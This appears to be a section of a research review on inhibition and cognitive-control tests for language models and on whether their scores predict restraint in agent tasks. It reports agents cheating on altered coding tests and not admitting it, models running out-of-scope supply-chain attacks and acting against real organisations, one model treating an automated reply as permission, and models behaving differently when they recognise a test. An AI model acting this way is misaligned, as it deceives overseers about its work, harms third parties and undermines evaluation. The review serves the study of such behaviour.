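### Whether scoring could explain the Stroop collapse

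In the Stroop experiment, GPT-4o's score fell steeply as the word lists grew longer. TechRadar describes the figures as percentages of ink colours that the model named correctly. If that is accurate, each word counted separately, and an all-or-nothing scoring rule can't have caused the fall.

A news report is weak evidence of how researchers scored an experiment, so the figures may instead be percentages of lists with every word correct. In that case, the accuracy on each word would be the nth root of the score, where n is the number of words in the list.

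| Words in list | Reported score | Accuracy on each word if only perfect lists counted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | 57% | 95% |
| 20 | 22% | 93% |
| 40 | 15% | 95% |

On that reading, accuracy on each word would fall by about five percentage points between lists of five and lists of twenty, then recover slightly, so control would not collapse. A person who named 95% of colours correctly would get a perfect list of forty only 13% of the time, so GPT-4o's 15% would be comparable to human performance.

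Even then, the models would make more mistakes on coloured words than on coloured Xs, but the interference would lower accuracy on each word by a few percentage points rather than cause near-total failure. The models named the colours of X strings almost perfectly, and a model would need about 99.9% accuracy on each item to get 97% of forty-item lists completely right.

Skipped words could also lower the score, even if each word counted separately. If a model skipped the tenth word in a list of forty and made no other mistakes, scoring its answers by position would give it about 23%, plus a few accidental matches. The tested model's success with X strings suggests that it could usually keep its place, so skipping could explain a lower score only if the conflicting words caused it. The model's answers, listed in order, would show whether it had skipped any words.

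### What changes as models get larger

If a control capacity began at a threshold, it might appear once models reached a certain size. CogBattery offers some evidence on this because its models vary widely in size. The table shows the average difference between models and people, both for all 54 models and for the nine with at least 27 billion parameters and no built-in thinking stage. The first four rows are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean that models made more mistakes than people.

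| Measure | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors caused by conflict | 32.0 | 4.3 |
| Flanker: extra errors caused by conflict | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Go/no-go: false alarms | 4.0 | −21.4 |
| 2-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | −0.141 | −0.026 |

The clearest trend is in confidence. Hou and colleagues estimate that the AUROC rises by 0.123 for every tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% interval from 0.060 to 0.187. At that rate, doubling a model's size would add about 0.04, and a model at the group average of 0.57 would need to be roughly fourteen times as large to reach the human figure of 0.71.

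The Stroop gap shrinks to 4.3 points in the largest models, and only three of these nine models had more interference than people. But the interval for this gap runs from −3.1 to 14.2 points, and the trend across all the models is not reliable. A smaller gap could also come from a weaker habit rather than stronger inhibition.

The n-back results don't improve with model size. Seven of the nine largest models made more false alarms on ordinary letters than people did, and their average excess was larger than the average across all models. The excess grew by an estimated 16.7 points for every tenfold increase in size, though this trend falls just short of statistical significance. Across all 13 tasks, larger models are not consistently closer to people, so there is no sign of a single size at which the control capacities appear together.

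But these results can't rule out a jump within each capacity. The estimate for confidence assumes a steady trend, so even a sudden change would appear as a slope. Averages can also hide jumps. If ten models went from 0% to 100% on a test, each at a different size, their average would rise in steps of only 10 points and look fairly gradual.

The trend with model size may also differ between families. On the metacognition task in his battery, Cacioli found that the withdraw delta fell from 30.1 to 11.2 points as Qwen models got larger, rose from 17.1 to 27.7 between GPT-5.4 nano and the full GPT-5.4, and stayed almost flat in Gemma. Each trend is based on only three models, each tested once, and the largest Qwen model was a specialised coding model, so size was not the only difference. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every family would reach a threshold at the same size,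 or at all.

To find a real jump, researchers would need to test one model at many points in training, on several kinds of conflict. Each time, they would measure the strength of its habits and record both the probability of each answer and whether the model answered correctly. If the model suddenly began to override strong habits in the Stroop, flanker and go/no-go tasks at the same point in training, and the probabilities of the correct answers jumped too, that would be good evidence that inhibition has a threshold. Philosophers could still disagree about whether the model had become an agent.

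## Whether test scores predict restraint in real tasks

Someone who lets an AI system work through her email wants to know whether it will send or delete things without permission, and may not care whether it is an agent in the philosopher's sense. A test of inhibition has predictive validity if its scores predict such outcomes, just as an entrance exam does if students with higher marks go on to do better on the course.

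There is good reason to call a test score "inhibition" if models that score low also fail to hold back in real tasks. Otherwise, the score may measure little more than skill at Stroop and go/no-go tests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet demonstrated such links for the faculties in the DeepMind framework.

A correlation between scores and conduct would not be enough on its own. Suppose that, across many models, inhibition scores correlate at −0.5 with how often agents break their instructions. General ability could explain this if it correlates at 0.7 with inhibition and at −0.6 with broken instructions. The correlation that remains after removing general ability is:

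(−0.5 − 0.7 × (−0.6)) / √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = −0.14

The inhibition score would then add little to what a general benchmark already shows.

In experiments by Jung and colleagues, models' scores on attitude questionnaires did not match their behaviour, so test scores may not predict restraint in real tasks either.

### Unable to hold back, or not inclined to

An agent that takes a forbidden shortcut may be unable to hold back, or it may be able to but not disposed to. The first is a lack of capability and the second is a matter of propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that the two need different mathematics. More of a capability never hurts, whereas a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. They therefore replace the usual rising curve with a hill:

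P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), θ is the strength of the propensity, and l and u are the ends of the "ideal band" for the task. The steepness of the curve's sides depends on a, and A scales its peak to 1.

One example offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average value, $15. A model with too little risk aversion may choose the chance of $500, and one with too much may take the $10. The ideal range of risk aversion for this item is −3 to 1. If the parameter a is 1.65, a model at −1 is almost certain to choose well, a model at 1 does so about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 about 4%.

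Restraint in real tasks probably has an ideal range too. An agent that never asks before acting will sometimes delete the wrong files, while one that asks about everything will get very little done. A go/no-go test penalises a model that never presses, but it can't show how often an agent managing someone's inbox should ask before acting.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave 12 models easy questions, so that lack of ability would not limit their answers. They kept the questions the same and used seven system prompts to push each propensity up or down. In most cases, the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. Llama 3.2 was among the exceptions. It still tended not to answer beyond its knowledge when the prompt encouraged it to, and the researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the prompt or unable to follow it.

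Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether adding propensities to the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues helps predict which questions a model will get right. Adding them raised the AUROC by an average of 0.019 on unfamiliar benchmarks and by 0.0015 on familiar ones, though the second gain could easily be chance. Both gains are small, but the benchmarks consisted of questions rather than agent tasks. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents and leave that to future work.

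Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, have since extended the method to 28 propensities. These include conscientiousness and the tendency to prefer immediate rewards, but not inhibition. So far they have checked the test items but not used them to measure any system's propensities. When a second model rated each item's band, its rating matched the intended band exactly on 30.5% of items and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

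### The same task under different instructions

To separate capability from propensity, a researcher can keep the task fixed and vary the instruction or the incentive. If an agent breaks a rule 60% of the time by default but only 2% of the time when the rule is spelled out, it can hold back. If the rate stays near 60% even when the rule is clear and the stakes are high, inability becomes a more likely explanation, although a very strong tendency to break the rule would produce the same result.

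Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ran an experiment close to this design in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests that check the code in programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In one task, the correct result is 2 but the altered test requires 3. The instructions give the specification priority, so an agent can pass only by violating them. Its cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

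This resembles a Stroop test for coding agents. They normally have to make the tests pass, so they probably have a habit of doing so, which here conflicts with the instruction. The table shows how often two models, both now old, cheated on tasks whose tests also contradicted one another.

| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Loose instruction | 92% | Over 85% |
| Short problems | Strict instruction | 1% | 33% |
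| Large software projects | Strict instruction | 54% | 49% |
| Large software projects | Strict instruction and an option to stop | 9% | 12% |

The loosest instruction included the words "pass all tests", so some of the cheating could have been an attempt to obey. But when Zhong and colleagues removed those words, the cheating rate stayed above 85% for both models. Under the strict instruction, the agent was supposed to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. This reduced GPT-5's cheating to almost nothing on short problems, which is good evidence that GPT-5 could refrain from cheating on them.

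GPT-5 may have been able to hold back from cheating on large projects, even though it still cheated more than half the time there under a strict instruction. The rate fell to 9% when it could hand the problem to a person and end the task. Ending the task also leaves fewer chances to cheat, but this probably explains only a little of the drop, because allowing several submissions instead of one raised cheating only from 33% to 38% on average across the models.

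Claude Opus 4.1 responded less to a stricter instruction and to the option to stop. On large projects, it cheated 55% of the time with a looser instruction and 50% with the strict one. The option to stop reduced its cheating much less than it reduced cheating by OpenAI's models. Claude may have been less able to hold back, or these changes may not have affected its reasons for cheating.

The strict instruction changes more than the model's inclination. It also makes contradictions easier to notice by telling the model to look for them, and it repeats what matters. A cleaner test of propensity would keep the wording the same and change only the reward for passing.

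If a Stroop score measures the ability to inhibit, it should predict cheating under a strict instruction better than cheating under a loose one, where disposition has more influence. To test this, researchers would need Stroop scores and cheating rates for the same models, and a few dozen models rather than the eight in ImpossibleBench.

### How cheating changes a measure of ability

Poor restraint can also make other scores hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard harness. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

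| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, though it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's later update to its task set, in November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

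METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A cheating rate therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, just as a tool-switching score depends partly on the harness.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. The news site The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability and thinks the details of training matter a lot. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more on large projects. The two results come from different models and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

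AISI also found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. This would be a failure of self-monitoring only if the models had not detected that they were breaking a rule, and they may have detected it without saying so.

A few models have taken both kinds of test. GPT-5 did about as well as people on the text version of card sorting used by Haznitrama and colleagues, but cheated on 76% of the large-project tasks in which Zhong and colleagues had altered a single expected result. It cheated on only 2.9% of the equivalent short problems. GPT-5.4 ranked fifth of 19 models in Cacioli's battery for withdrawing wrong answers more often than right ones, and had the highest of the four cheating rates above. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, and neither card sorting nor the withdrawal test measures inhibition.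 These results do show that a model can score well on one control capacity and still cheat often.

### Actions outside the permitted scope

In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which OpenAI's models could attack software outside their task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, so these rates are for the models alone, not the product that people use.

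AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly limit the agent to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behaviour.

The models also differed in a way that the completed attacks don't show. Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that Astra recognised that it needed approval. Its weakness in these runs was going ahead without it, much like a model that doubts an answer and keeps it anyway.

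OpenAI reports the opposite order for the two newer models, with Astra less likely to break safety and security rules across OpenAI's own alignment tests as a whole. Both findings could be right, since a model may be more careful than another in most situations and less careful in one. If the order does change between two situations, a single inhibition score can't predict it in both.

In July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity evaluation on the live internet, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

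Even these rates can be misleading, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. Counting actions would count one lapse many times, but counting runs would give a brief lapse the same weight as one that lasted for days. The software developer Simon Willison also quotes AISI's technical report as saying that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

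### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It weakens all of these measures, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. AISI considers evaluation awareness the main limitation of its Astra simulations, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

Models commonly seem to have the information needed to recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Information that an outsider can read from the activations may not affect what the model does, and the same is true of the probabilities behind its answers.

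A simple calculation shows how much it could matter if it did. Let w be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test:

observed rate = w × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − w) × rate when it doesn't

If Astra recognised the simulation in 60% of runs, we can't tell from the observed attack rate of 29.2% how often it attacked in the other runs. Its attack rate in those runs could be anywhere from zero, if it attacked only when it recognised the simulation, to 73%, if it attacked only when it didn't.

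Evidence is mixed on whether models show more or less restraint when they recognise a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that models refuse more often when they write that they are being tested, whether they think the test concerns their abilities or their safety. This correlation may not be causal, since a suspicious request could prompt both the remark and the refusal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that intervene directly. In one, changing models' internal representations of being tested altered their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

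These findings are compatible if recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are separate steps. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) recommends distinguishing them. Deleting a model's remark that it is being tested may leave its recognition of the test in place. For the same reason, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it believed the situation was real.

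Tests of cognitive control are especially easy for models to recognise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the Stroop task from an image with no instructions. A good inhibition score may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it detects an inhibition test, and researchers would have to compare the score with the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

AI companies, at least, have records of how models behave in real tasks. METR says OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its staff's use of models revealed several incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR also warns that if monitoring found far fewer incidents with a future model, that model might be better behaved or might only have learned to avoid detection.
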